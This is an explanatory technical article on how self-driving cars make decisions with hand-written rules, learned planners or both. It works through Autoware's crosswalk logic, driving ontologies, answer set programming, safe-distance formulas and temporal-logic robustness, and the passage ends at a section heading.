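# Symbolic and learned decision-making in self-driving cars

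## How does a self-driving car get from sensor data to steering?

A self-driving car uses software to do some or all of a human driver's work. The software reads the sensors, estimates what is around the car, chooses what to do next, and then steers, accelerates and brakes. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades these systems from level 0, where the software may warn the driver or briefly intervene, to level 5, where the software never needs a human to intervene. Most designs have two main parts, which *Self-Driving Cars* (Badue, Guidolini and colleagues, 2019) calls the perception system and the decision-making system.

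A self-driving car's decisions are symbolic when its software follows rules that people wrote, and learned when it runs a model trained on data or in simulation. A hybrid planner does some of each. All three kinds of system turn new sensor readings into a new plan about ten times a second. Following this cycle through one scene is the easiest way to see where rules and learning come in.

### One pass through the cycle

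Suppose a self-driving car is travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) towards a pedestrian crossing without traffic lights. The car whose decisions are being discussed is usually called the ego vehicle. A pedestrian is walking towards the same crossing, and the two paths meet 40 metres ahead of the car and 4.2 metres ahead of the pedestrian. This example uses Autoware, an open-source driving system, because its developers document each stage publicly. Other systems divide the stages differently.

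The first stage, perception, takes in camera images, radar data, point clouds from lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), the car's own position and a detailed map. According to Autoware's *Perception component design*, detectors, many of them neural networks, find the objects in this data and classify them, for example as cars, bicycles or pedestrians. A tracker then gives each object an identity and estimates its velocity. For this scene, the result is a short record of one pedestrian, with their position and their velocity of 1.4 metres per second towards the road. Perception also outputs a grid that marks blind spots, such as the pavement behind a parked van. The location of the crossing comes from the map. *Rise of the Autonomous Machines* (2021) describes a level 4 system (driverless within set limits) that produces two-dimensional detections 30 times a second and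 three-dimensional ones 10 times a second.

Prediction uses the tracked objects and the map to estimate where each object will go. *MoDitector* (2025) represents the prediction for object $i$ at time $t$ as a list of future positions $p^i_{t+1}, \dots, p^i_{t+H}$, where $H$ is the number of time steps ahead. Autoware's version assigns a probability to each path, so the pedestrian might have one likely path over the crossing and a less likely one along the pavement. This stage also typically runs about ten times a second (10 Hz).

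The next step is to choose a manoeuvre, a discrete driving choice such as keeping the lane, yielding or overtaking. The choice covers the next several seconds. In Autoware's default setting, a hand-written module makes it at crossings. Autoware's *Crosswalk* documentation defines two quantities: the time the ego vehicle needs to reach the predicted collision point (TTC) and the time the pedestrian needs to reach it (TTV). The car drives on without a stop in two cases:

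- it will be through well before the pedestrian arrives: $\mathrm{TTC} + m_1 < \mathrm{TTV}$
- the pedestrian will be clear well before the car arrives: $\mathrm{TTV} + m_2 < \mathrm{TTC}$

Otherwise the module inserts a stop point into the car's path. The documentation's example margins are $m_1 = 4$ seconds and $m_2 = 13$ seconds. Here TTC is 4 seconds and TTV is 3, so neither condition holds and the car yields. If the pedestrian had been 14 metres from the collision point, TTV would have been 10 seconds and the car would have kept going.

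If stopping at the usual place would require braking harder than the preferred limit, the module moves the stop point closer to the crossing. If even strong braking would not be enough, an optional setting cancels the stop. TTC depends on the car's future speed, but the final speed profile does not exist yet, so the module assumes constant speed. According to the documentation, this is the main reason the yielding decision is sometimes too aggressive or too cautious.

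Trajectory planning turns the manoeuvre into a trajectory, which is a path with a time attached to each position. The planner receives a rough path, the area in which the car may drive, and the stop point. It outputs a sequence of positions, velocities and accelerations which, according to Autoware's *Planning component design*, usually covers 10 seconds in steps of 0.1 seconds. If the car is travelling at 10 metres per second and the stop point is 36 metres ahead, steady braking at $v^2/2d = 100/72 \approx 1.4$ metres per second squared stops the car after 7.2 seconds, and the remaining points hold it there. A real planner would ease into the braking. A separate validator checks the trajectory before it goes to control.

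Some systems combine the last two stages. *Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) covers them together because some behaviour planners do more than choose a manoeuvre. In either arrangement, the planner computes a new trajectory from updated positions every tenth of a second, so most of each trajectory goes unused.

Control, the last stage, compares the planned trajectory with the car's actual motion and computes a steering angle, a speed and an acceleration. An adapter converts these into commands for the particular vehicle. Autoware's *Control component design* describes model predictive control as the default for steering. This method simulates the car's motion a short way ahead and picks the steering that follows the path best. A simpler controller handles speed by correcting the gap between target and actual speed. Autoware's *Trajectory Follower Nodes* gives a default control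 period of 0.03 seconds, so control runs about three times for every update of a 10 Hz planner.

Control seldom reasons about traffic rules, largely because of the inputs it receives. The trajectory follower receives a trajectory, the car's current motion and its current steering angle. It gets no information about pedestrians or crossings, because earlier stages have already turned the duty to yield into a series of decreasing target speeds. Timing is another reason. *Rise of the Autonomous Machines* points out that control has to issue a command before its deadline even when perception is late, and a program that derives conclusions from a changing set of facts may take longer in a busy scene than in an empty one. The checks at this level are mostly physical. Autoware, for example, has an emergency-braking check, a lane-departure check and a gate that limits sudden steering changes.

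### Who specifies the decision

The crossing module is a simple example of symbolic decision-making because people chose its concepts (crossing, pedestrian, collision point), wrote its two inequalities and set its margins. An engineer who wants the car to yield to more distant pedestrians can raise $m_1$ from 4 seconds to 5 and predict which cases will change.

Autoware also includes the Diffusion Planner, a neural network that takes in the tracked objects, the map, the route and the traffic lights and outputs trajectories. Whether it yields at the crossing depends on weights learned in training. There is no line of code for that decision, so an engineer who wants to change it can change the data or the training and then test the result. Autoware's stated reason for wanting such a planner is that merging and giving way involve negotiation between drivers, which a model can learn from human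 driving without anyone coding it by hand.

Decision-making is symbolic when a person specifies the decision in rules, and learned when a training process specifies it in weights. A symbolic decision module can still depend on neural networks elsewhere in the car, as the crossing module does when it relies on learned detectors to find the pedestrian. Producing sentences that look like reasoning does not make software symbolic. *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes the reasoning of large language models as learned deliberation, not symbolic reasoning in the classical sense.

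This distinction is separate from the one between modular and end-to-end systems, though people often confuse the two. A modular system has separate stages with defined interfaces, like the cycle above. An end-to-end system is learned and trained as a whole, from sensor data to trajectory or control. *When Planners Meet Reality* (Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues, 2025) notes that modular planners can be rule-based or learned. For example, Autoware's *Architecture 2.0* describes a launch setting that replaces the rule-based planner with the learned Diffusion Planner, while the surrounding stages stay in place and the same validator passes the trajectory to control. Motional, a self-driving car company, has done something similar on real vehicles. In *Lab2Car*, Heim, Suárez-Ruiz and colleagues (2024) ran a learned planner called Urban Driver on a private test track, with perception, prediction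 and map data from the company's ordinary modules.

| System | What the planner reads | What settles the manoeuvre | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoware, default setting | Objects, predicted paths, map | Written rules and margins | Modular |
| Autoware, Diffusion Planner | Objects, map, route, traffic lights | Trained weights | Modular |
| Urban Driver inside Lab2Car | Objects, map | Trained weights, within written constraints | Modular |
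| VAD, an optional Autoware package | Six camera images | Trained weights | End-to-end |

In a modular system, engineers can trace a fault to a stage, but an early error affects later stages, and the interface between stages discards information. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, gives the example of a detector that reports only a box and a class label. At the crossing, that might omit that the pedestrian is looking at a phone. An end-to-end system can in principle use such a cue, but it is hard to find out whether it did. Kapse uses "hybrid" for systems that combine modular and end-to-end parts, while Hagedorn and colleagues use it for planners that combine learned components with hand-written rules, which is the relevant meaning for decision-making.

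In 1989 a small neural network called ALVINN steered a vehicle directly from a 30-by-32-unit camera image and a laser range finder. Rule-based systems then dominated the competitions that DARPA, the US military's research agency, held between 2004 and 2007. In the last competition, six of the 11 finalists completed a 60-mile course through simulated city traffic within the time limit. The cars in second and third place, Junior and Odin, chose their behaviour with finite state machines, according to *Safety of autonomous vehicles* (2023). Such a machine typically has one state for each manoeuvre and hand-written conditions for switching between them. Deep learning later revived the neural-network approach, first with networks that predicted a human driver's steering angle and then with learned planners that can replace the state machine in a modular system.

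### Training and testing a learned planner

Imitation learning adjusts a model's weights until its output comes close to what human drivers did in recorded drives. No set of recordings covers every situation, and small errors can add up and carry the car into situations that the recordings don't contain.

In reinforcement learning, the model drives, usually in simulation, and receives a numerical reward that, for example, goes up with progress along the route and down with collisions. Training adjusts the model's weights to increase the total reward. This method needs no recordings of human driving, but it takes a great deal of simulated driving.

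An open-loop test gives a planner a recorded situation and measures how far its planned trajectory is from the one the human driver took. The test never executes the plan, so the next situation comes from the recording regardless of what the planner chose.

In a closed-loop test, the planner drives the simulated car, and its decisions affect what happens next. The score depends on factors such as collisions, progress and comfort, so a trajectory that differs from the human driver's can score just as well.

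The two tests can disagree about the same planner. A planner that stops two metres earlier than the human did at the crossing loses open-loop marks even though it drove well. One that brakes slightly too late at every step may still score well, because the recording returns the car to the human driver's position each time. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) cites a comparison of 45 models and warns that good open-loop results do not necessarily mean good driving. Hagedorn and colleagues make the stronger claim that open-loop scores do not correlate with performance on the road.

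### Where symbolic knowledge can enter

Rules can affect a decision without determining all of it. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) surveys methods for nearly every stage, and most of these methods introduce rules at one of five points.

Symbolic methods can first be used in describing the scene. Software can link the detected objects to an ontology, a formal vocabulary of the kinds of things in a domain and the relations between them, and derive facts that are not in the detectors' output. Manas and colleagues describe a method that uses an ontology to infer objects the sensors probably missed. At a crossing, the software might derive that a pedestrian has priority over a car.

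Symbolic knowledge can also influence the choice of manoeuvre, as it does in the crossing module. Another design in the survey links a state machine to a database of traffic regulations and removes manoeuvres that are illegal at the car's location, such as overtaking in a no-passing zone. The planner then chooses from the remaining manoeuvres.

Later in the pipeline, a rule can bound the trajectory. The duty to yield becomes an inequality, $s(t) \le s_{\text{stop}}$, meaning that the car's position along its path must not pass the stop point while the pedestrian has priority. An optimiser then looks for the best trajectory that satisfies it. Engineers can instead write the rule as a penalty, which lets the car break the rule but gives trajectories that do so a worse score. Lab2Car takes a rough trajectory from any planner, learned or not, and builds bounds of this kind around it from the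 map and the predicted paths of other road users.

A rule can also check the finished plan. Autoware's designers intend a selector to take candidate trajectories from several planners, including end-to-end ones, remove those that fail safety and traffic-rule checks, and rank the rest. Version 2.0.0 contains the selector's code but does not yet launch it. Checking is easier to add to an opaque planner than bounding because it needs only the planner's output. But a check can only reject plans, so if every candidate drives through the crossing, the car needs another source for a plan that stops.

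The remaining place to add a rule is training. A reward can include a term for obeying traffic rules, and a loss function, the quantity that training reduces, can include a penalty for outputs that contradict a logical constraint. Unless engineers also build the rule into the running system, the car doesn't check it at the crossing, and how well the planner obeys it there depends on how well the training carries over to that street.

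## How does an ontology turn detected objects into driving conclusions?

A detector produces labels and positions, but the label "school bus" doesn't include the fact that other drivers sometimes have to stop for a school bus. An ontology lets people write down such knowledge in a form that software can combine with the latest detections.

A driving ontology has classes, which are kinds of things (school bus, pedestrian, lane), and relations, which connect things (a vehicle is *in* a lane, a lane is *part of* a road). It also has axioms, which hold in every scene, such as "every school bus is a bus". Engineers write all of these in advance. Perception and the map supply the facts about the current scene while the car is driving.

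### A school bus in the oncoming lane

Suppose perception reports a school bus with flashing lights in the oncoming lane. Together with the map, this gives three facts:

- Object $b$ is a school bus, and its lights are flashing.
- $b$ is in lane 2, and the ego vehicle is in lane 1.
- Lanes 1 and 2 are both part of road $R$.

The ontology supplies three axioms:

- Every school bus is a bus, and every bus is a vehicle.
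- A school bus with flashing lights is a boarding bus, meaning that children may be getting on or off.
- A vehicle in a lane is on the road that the lane is part of.

An engineer has also written one traffic rule:

$$\text{BoardingBus}(x) \land \text{onRoad}(x, r) \land \text{onRoad}(\text{ego}, r) \rightarrow \text{mustStopFor}(\text{ego}, x)$$

A reasoner is a program that derives the conclusions that follow from given facts and rules. Here it needs four steps:

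1. $b$ is a school bus with flashing lights, so $b$ is a boarding bus.
2. $b$ is a bus and therefore a vehicle. It is in lane 2, so it is on road $R$.
3. The ego vehicle is in lane 1, so it is also on road $R$.
4. A boarding bus and the ego vehicle are on the same road, so the ego vehicle must stop for $b$.

The rule has no condition on the direction of travel, so it covers an oncoming bus without a separate entry. It is simplified, though, and the engineer has to add a condition if, for example, the local law exempts oncoming traffic on a road with a central barrier.

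An ontology avoids many of the rows that a lookup table would need, because each class inherits the rules of the broader classes it belongs to. A table could give the same answer with one row (school bus, flashing, oncoming, stop), but to cover 40 kinds of object, four positions and two states of the lights, it needs 320 rows for one object and more than 50,000 for two. In an ontology, a rule about keeping a safe distance from vehicles applies to $b$ because the axioms make $b$ a vehicle. An engineer can extend all the vehicle rules to trams by adding the axiom "every tram is a vehicle".

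A reasoner can also check for contradictions. Suppose the ontology includes the axiom that nothing is both a vehicle and a pedestrian, and one detector labels an object a vehicle while another labels it a pedestrian. The reasoner can detect the contradiction but can't determine which label is wrong. The software has to resolve the conflict before drawing further conclusions, because in classical logic any conclusion follows from a contradiction. The check doesn't catch a mistaken label that contradicts nothing, such as "school bus" for a yellow delivery van.

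Many driving ontologies use the Web Ontology Language (OWL), a standard format for which reasoners already exist. *Knowledge Integration Strategies in Autonomous Vehicle Prediction and Planning* (Manas and Paschke, 2025) describes a system that used OWL to represent vehicles' positions relative to the road and combined this with a statistical model to predict manoeuvres. Another system in the survey used ontologies specific to intersections to make rule-based decisions.

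### When nobody has reported a pedestrian

The school bus rule depends on something that the perception system detected. Rules that require something to be absent are harder. For example, a rule might let the car go if the light is green and nobody is in the crossing, and the perception system might detect a green light and no pedestrians.

Suppose no stated fact places a pedestrian in the crossing. A reasoner using the closed-world assumption treats anything not stated as false, so it concludes that the crossing is empty and the car may go. Under the open-world assumption, anything not stated is unknown, so the reasoner can't conclude that the car may go.

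| What the facts contain, with a green light | Permission to go, closed world | Permission to go, open world |
|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian is in the crossing | No | No |
| Nothing about the crossing | Yes | Doesn't follow |
| The crossing is empty | Yes | Yes |

OWL uses the open-world assumption. *Goal-Oriented Logic-based Semantic Communication* (Saz, Xu and Fekri, 2026) in effect does too. It encodes 152 rules from the California Driver Handbook in logic. In this system, observing only that an object is a pedestrian rules out half of the possible complete descriptions of that object and a second object. Everything else about the two remains undetermined, including whether the pedestrian is in the intersection.

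Neither the closed-world nor the open-world assumption is safe in all cases. Under the first, a car treats a pedestrian hidden behind a parked van as absent, and under the second, it can wait at a green light indefinitely unless some component positively reports that the crossing is empty. An engineer can combine the two by applying the closed-world assumption only where the sensors have a clear view. Autoware's perception, for example, already outputs a grid of blind spots, so a rule could count the crossing as empty only if no pedestrian has been detected there and no blind spot overlaps it.

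### Defaults and exceptions

Drivers rely on rules that normally hold but have exceptions, such as "go on green unless someone is in the crossing". Answer set programming (ASP), a form of logic programming, can express this directly:

```
go      :- green, not blocked.
blocked :- pedestrian(P), in_crossing(P).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if", and `not blocked` means that the program cannot derive `blocked`. A solver searches for answer sets, which are sets of conclusions consistent with the facts and rules. To test a candidate set, it deletes every rule with a `not` condition that the set contradicts, removes the remaining `not` conditions, and derives whatever follows. If the result matches the candidate, the candidate is an answer set.

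If the only fact is `green`, the candidate {green, go} passes. It doesn't contain `blocked`, so the top rule reduces to "go if green", and the derivation gives {green, go}. The candidate {green, blocked} fails because nothing supports `blocked`. If a pedestrian is also in the crossing, the program derives `blocked`, and `go` disappears from the answer. In classical logic, by contrast, new facts can add conclusions but never remove them. Wei and AbdAlmageed (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework Combining Inductive and Deductive Reasoning for Autonomous Driving Planning*, chose ASP partly because it handles cases like stopping for a pedestrian when the light is green.

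The `not` in this program is a closed-world step. ASP also has a stricter negation, which would require an explicit fact that the crossing is not blocked. Whoever writes the rule therefore has to decide, each time they negate a condition, whether the lack of a report from perception is enough to treat the condition as false.

In *AUTO-DISCERN*, Kothawade, Khandelwal and colleagues (2021) built a decision system for a self-driving car from 35 rules. Each action has default conditions for considering it and exceptions that block it. For example, the car considers moving into the left lane if there is an obstacle ahead, but an exception blocks the move if the left lane isn't clear. Their solver works backwards from a question ("which action?") and prints the derivation. In the derivation for one merge, the car changes lane because it intends to merge and the left lane is clear, and the lane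 is clear because "there is no evidence" that it isn't. The solver would print the same derivation if the detectors had missed a car in the left lane.

Kothawade and colleagues argue that such a system always decides correctly if its rules and inputs are correct. That is nearly true by definition, and the difficulty is in getting the rules and inputs right. They tested the rules on hand-labelled scenes from KITTI, a set of recordings from real streets, so the results don't show how the rules perform with a real detector's output.

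### Road users who have passed out of sight

When a car ahead turns right and hides a cyclist, the detectors stop reporting the cyclist. A program that treated undetected objects as absent would drop the cyclist from the scene. Suchan, Bhatt and Varadarajan (2019), in *Out of Sight But Not Out of Mind*, use ASP to keep track of the cyclist through abduction, which is reasoning from an observation to an explanation for it.

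For each video frame, a neural network detects objects, and a filter predicts where each tracked object should now be. The ASP program must then account for every track and every detection. It can match a track to a detection, end it, suspend it, resume it or ignore it. A match is allowed only if the object types agree, the detector is confident enough and the predicted and detected boxes overlap enough. Suspending a track also requires an explanation, for example that the object went behind another one, which is allowed only if the two objects' boxes overlap in the image. The solver picks the allowed interpretation in which the fewest tracks start or end, and breaks ties by choosing the one with the best overlap between predicted and detected boxes.

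In one example, a car disappears at frame 179 as another car turns left in front of it. The program concludes that the turning car is hiding the first car, extends the hidden car's earlier motion, and predicts that it will reappear at frame 202. Another rule issues a warning if the predicted position is in front of the ego vehicle, and the control software could use this warning to slow the vehicle down.

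Suchan and colleagues compared tracking with and without these explanations, using a standard accuracy score that falls with every missed object, false alarm and mix-up of identities. On KITTI, the score rose from 45.7% to 50.5% for cars and from 28.7% to 32.6% for pedestrians. Most of the improvement in consistency came from a drop in the number of times a car's track switched to a different car, from 1,097 to 165. However, remembering objects also raised the number of false alarms for cars from 785 to 1,311. *Commonsense Visual Sensemaking for Autonomous Driving* (Suchan, Bhatt and Varadarajan, 2020), a longer version of the work, added crowd videos filmed from slightly above, where few people are fully hidden, and the gain was only 1.2 percentage points.

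These experiments measured tracking on recorded video, not driving. The method can only maintain a track for a road user it has already detected, so it has no track to suspend for a child who was already behind the van when the ego vehicle arrived.

Other cars may have seen the child, though. In the system that Saz and colleagues propose, connected cars send facts to a roadside computer, which applies the traffic rules and sends conclusions back. A language model in each car then chooses the action. Bandwidth is limited, so each car must choose what to send. In ten scenarios in CARLA, a driving simulator, cars that sent the facts most relevant to the rules had no collisions. Under the same bandwidth limit, cars that ignored relevance when choosing facts had 16 collisions, at least one in every scenario. The simulation gave the cars text descriptions of what was in their line of sight, so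 it did not include detector errors.

### Predicting what the detectors missed

When a ball bounces into a residential street, a car's detectors may report the ball but no child, though a human driver would expect one. In *Knowledge-infused Learning for Entity Prediction in Driving Scenes*, Wickramarachchi, Henson and Sheth (2021) try to make software predict the child too. They call this task knowledge-based entity prediction.

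The first step is to turn each scene into a knowledge graph, a network of facts in the form (thing, relation, thing), using the vocabulary of the Driving Scene Ontology. A scene has a time and a location, comes before or after other scenes, and *includes* entities, which are either objects or events. The 38 classes of entity come from the labels in PandaSet, a dataset of drives in San Francisco and Silicon Valley. A typical path in the graph runs from scene 5 to car 7 and from car 7 to the class Car. An added link directly from scene 5 to Car lets a program predict that connection in one step.

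The program makes this prediction using learned scores rather than deduction. A training algorithm assigns a list of numbers to every item and relation in the graph so that true facts get high scores. TransE, the simplest of the three algorithms tested, scores a fact $(h, r, t)$ as $-\lVert h + r - t \rVert$, so a fact scores well when adding the numbers for the relation $r$ to those for the first item $h$ gives a result close to the numbers for the second item $t$. To find what a scene is missing, the program scores the candidate classes and ranks them.

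The main measure is Hits@K, the share of test questions for which the correct class is among the top $K$:

$$\text{Hits@}K = \frac{\text{number of questions with the correct class ranked } K \text{ or better}}{\text{number of questions}}$$

A Hits@1 of 0.87 therefore means that the correct class came first 87% of the time. Wickramarachchi and colleagues reached this figure with one algorithm, HolE, on one dataset:

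| Hits@1 | TransE | HolE | ConvKB |
|---|---|---|---|
| PandaSet | 0.16 | 0.87 | 0.11 |
| NuScenes | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| PandaSet, without individual objects | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| PandaSet, with extra map data | 0.18 | 0.69 | 0.13 |

Manas and colleagues cite 0.87 for PandaSet and NuScenes together, but the best result on NuScenes was 0.31. Wickramarachchi and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because NuScenes, which was recorded in Boston and Singapore, has more varied scenes and gives an object a new identifier in every frame, leaving the graph with few facts about each object. Adding knowledge from map data didn't help much. It increased the number of classes by 34% but the number of facts by only 3%, and HolE's score fell.

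The 0.87 may also overstate how well the method would find a missed child. The test hides randomly chosen links from the graph. When it hides the direct link from scene 5 to Car, the longer path through car 7 can remain in the training data and reveal the answer. This is consistent with HolE's score dropping to 0.11 when the graph had no individual objects. The paper's explanation is that HolE is better at using the many links that individual objects provide. Under either explanation, the higher score depends on individual objects, and a detector that misses a child adds no object for that child to the graph. The method also outputs only a class, so the planner would receive a warning that a child may be in the scene but not the child's location.

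### The work of writing rules, and the time to run them

An ontology can only represent the kinds of things that someone has put into it. Manas and Paschke list extensive manual engineering and poor scaling among the main weaknesses of the approach, and Manas and colleagues call encoding an entire traffic code "arduous". Researchers usually start with part of the traffic code, such as the rules for motorways.

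Part of the effort comes from how the rules are worded. *Mind the Gaps* (2025) translates the UK Highway Code's rules for junctions into logic. Some of these rules use "MUST" and rest directly on a statute. Most others describe what a good driver should do, in terms that people understand but software may not be able to apply. One rule is to wait for "a safe gap in the traffic". Somebody has to decide what counts as safe before a program can apply that rule, just as somebody had to choose the margins in Autoware's crossing module.

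Shared vocabularies and language models can reduce the work of writing definitions and rules. ASAM OpenXOntology, an industry standard, provides reusable definitions of traffic concepts. *SafeAuto* (2025) uses GPT-4o to rewrite the California Driver Handbook in the form "When [conditions], you should/should not [action] (unless [conditions])" and then translate each sentence into logic. The "unless" clause keeps exceptions attached to the rule. Someone still has to check that the formulas preserve the handbook's meaning.

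According to Manas and Paschke, rule-based ontologies work well in structured places such as intersections but struggle with unfamiliar scenes. One response is to add a fallback, as in *From Scene Graphs to Answers* (2026), where a symbolic solver answers questions about a driving scene when it can and otherwise passes the relevant facts to a large language model. This works only if the solver detects when it has no answer, and default rules make that less likely. For example, the rule "go on green unless someone is in the crossing" also produces the answer "go" at a flooded crossing, unless someone has written an exception for floods.

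Then there is solving time. Suchan and colleagues' longer paper reports how long their program takes per frame on artificial scenes:

| Tracked objects | Time per frame |
|---|---|
| 5 | 23 ms |
| 10 | 31 ms |
| 20 | 62 ms |
| 50 | 512 ms |
| 100 | 3,996 ms |

A planner that runs ten times a second has 100 ms for everything. Processing 20 objects takes 62 ms, which fits, but 50 objects take more than 100 ms. (The paper gives 30 frames per second for 20 objects, but 62 ms per frame is about 16.) On the KITTI recordings, the program ran at about 34 frames per second, so it was fast enough for ordinary streets. Kothawade and colleagues' system averaged from 106 ms per frame on a campus to 413 ms in a city, with a worst case of 873 ms, on a laptop-class processor. They planned for one decision per second, which is slow for a car in traffic. Both sets of timings come from older hardware, but faster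 processors don't change how steeply the time grows with the number of objects. Going from 20 objects to 100 multiplied the first program's time by 64.

### Tracing a decision after a crash

Advocates of symbolic methods reply that the effort produces a record of why the car acted as it did, which a learned planner doesn't offer. *Knowledge-based Entity Prediction for Improved Machine Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Wickramarachchi, Henson and Sheth, 2022) compares this record to an aircraft's flight recorder. After a crash, investigators have sensor readings, detected objects and decisions for each moment. With a knowledge graph, they can also use the car's coordinates to find that it was in a school zone, look up the rules that apply there, and compare the recorded speed with the legal limit. Suchan and colleagues mention insurance claims and lawsuits as further uses.

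Kothawade and colleagues add that explicit rules are easier to change. To adapt their system to a country with different driving conventions, engineers would edit the rules, but would still have to retrain the detectors if the traffic signs looked different.

The printed derivation is an accurate account of the reasoning because it consists of the steps that the solver used. In the merge example, it would show an investigator that the report about the left lane was missing. To find out why, the investigator would have to examine the detector, which in most cars is a neural network.

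## How can a traffic rule be written so that a planner can measure a violation?

German traffic law requires drivers to keep a "sufficient distance" from the vehicle ahead. A court can decide after a crash whether the distance was sufficient, but a planner has to compare trajectories beforehand, so it needs a distance in metres, which the law often doesn't give. *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules* (Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff, 2016) points out that the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a treaty on which many countries base their traffic laws, does not clearly define how large a safe distance is. Engineers have to choose the number, as they do for the "safe gap" in the UK Highway Code.

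### From a duty to a distance

A common starting point is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a safety model from Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, present it as an interpretation of the "duty of care" in tort law, which is the duty to take reasonable care when one's actions could harm others. For a driver following another car, they interpret reasonable care as leaving enough room for this sequence:

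1. The front car suddenly brakes, at a rate of up to $b_f$.
2. The rear car takes a response time $\rho$ to react, and may accelerate at up to $a$ in the meantime.
3. The rear car then brakes at $b_r$ or harder until it stops.

If the rear car's speed is $v_r$ and the front car's is $v_f$, the smallest safe gap is

$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}$$

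or zero if the result is negative. The first two terms are the distance that the rear car covers before it reacts. The third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The response time is 1 second, the rear car may accelerate at 2 m/s² during it, and the braking rates are 4 m/s² behind and 8 m/s² ahead. The gap is then

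$$20 + 1 + \frac{22^2}{8} - \frac{20^2}{16} = 20 + 1 + 60.5 - 25 = 56.5 \text{ m}$$

If the engineer assumes that the rear car also brakes at 8 m/s², the third term falls to 30.25 and the gap to 26.25 metres. Changing this one assumption about brakes more than halves the gap, although the legal duty and the speeds stay the same.

The rule becomes safer but less practical if it assumes that the front car can brake harder. If the front car could stop instantly, the last term would disappear and the gap would be 81.5 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that traffic could not flow normally under that assumption. They argue that regulators should set the values, which could differ between human and robotic drivers and between dry and icy roads.

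Other interpretations give other distances. Manas and colleagues mention a two-second gap and a German rule of thumb, half the speedometer reading in metres. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020), in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, use a formula similar to the one in RSS, but with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, no acceleration during it, and braking of 10 m/s² behind and 10.5 m/s² ahead. (Manas and colleagues attribute the speedometer rule to this work, but its formula uses braking distances.)

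| Interpretation of "sufficient", both cars at 20 m/s | Gap |
|---|---|
| RSS, front car stops instantly | 81.5 m |
| RSS, rear car brakes at 4 m/s² | 56.5 m |
| Two seconds | 40 m |
| Half the speedometer reading | 36 m |
| RSS, rear car brakes at 8 m/s² | 26.25 m |
| Maierhofer and colleagues' values | 7 m |

RSS also includes a proof that a car following the rule never hits the car ahead. The cars cannot collide while the gap is safe. Once the gap becomes unsafe, the rear car must start braking at $b_r$ or harder by the end of its response time, and continue until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The formula leaves enough room for this. The proof fails if the front car reverses or brakes harder than $b_f$. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies the rule for two cars travelling in the same direction and for two travelling towards each other.

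Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff (2022), in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, object that RSS has no legal basis because its rules were not derived from national law. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' call for regulators to set the values partly answers this, since doing so would give the formula legal force. Without such a decision, a car that keeps the RSS distance satisfies its engineers' interpretation of the law, which a court could reject.

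### Stating what must hold over time

At a single moment, the duty is now an inequality: the gap minus $d_{\min}$ must be at least zero. But the duty applies throughout the drive, and other rules depend on the order of events, such as waiting until a pedestrian has crossed. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a language for stating what measured quantities must do over time. It has three main operators:

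- "Always $A$" means that $A$ holds at every step of a given period.
- "Eventually $A$" means that $A$ holds at one or more steps.
- "$A$ until $B$" means that $B$ becomes true during the period and $A$ holds at every step before that.

STL also assigns each trajectory a robustness value, which measures by how much the trajectory satisfies or violates a rule. A negative value means a violation. "Always" takes the lowest value over the period, and "eventually" takes the highest. "And" takes the lower of two values, and "not" reverses the sign.

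Suppose the gap exceeds the safe distance by 5, 2, −1 and 3 metres at the four steps of a planned trajectory. The robustness of "always keep the safe distance" is the lowest of these values, −1 metre, so the trajectory breaks the rule by 1 metre at its worst point. The robustness of "eventually keep the safe distance" is the highest, 5 metres.

"Until" combines both operations. Take the rule "stay behind the stop line until the pedestrian has left the lane":

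| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car's distance before the stop line (m) | 6 | 3 | 1 | −2 |
| Pedestrian's distance beyond the lane (m) | −2.4 | −1.0 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Value if the wait ends at this step (m) | −2.4 | −1.0 | 0.4 | 1 |

Each value in the bottom row is the lowest of the pedestrian's distance at that step and the car's distances at all earlier steps. For example, at step 4 it is the lowest of 1.8, 6, 3 and 1. The robustness is the highest value in the row, 1 metre. The car crosses the line at step 4, but the pedestrian has already left the lane, so the car obeys the rule.

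Robustness is more useful to a planner than a verdict of true or false. If one trajectory comes 1 metre too close and another comes 6 metres too close, both get a verdict of false, so a search that uses only verdicts cannot distinguish them. Robustness shows which is worse and whether a small change to a trajectory helps. Halder, Homburger and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Planning with Signal Temporal Logic Costs using Deterministic Path Integral Optimization*, describe two usual ways to turn robustness $\eta$ into a cost for the planner to minimise. The cost $-\eta$ rewards ever larger margins, so a car with no other goals would keep dropping back. The cost $-\min(0, \eta)$ is zero when the car obeys the rule and otherwise increases with the size of the violation.

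The standard definition of robustness counts only the worst moment, so margins of −1, −1, −1 and −1 metres give the same robustness as 5, 2, −1 and 3. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, give the example of two paths around a broken-down vehicle. Both leave the lane by the same distance and only one returns to it, but standard robustness for lane keeping can't distinguish them. Their measure adds a term for how long the violation lasts. They reject averaging because it can hide a serious violation. If a trajectory misses one requirement by 100 and meets another by 0.1, the average is about −50.

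An STL formula can include the RSS distance. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) uses such formulas to define when a motorway scenario from the international standard ISO 34502 counts as dangerous.

### Formalising the German traffic code

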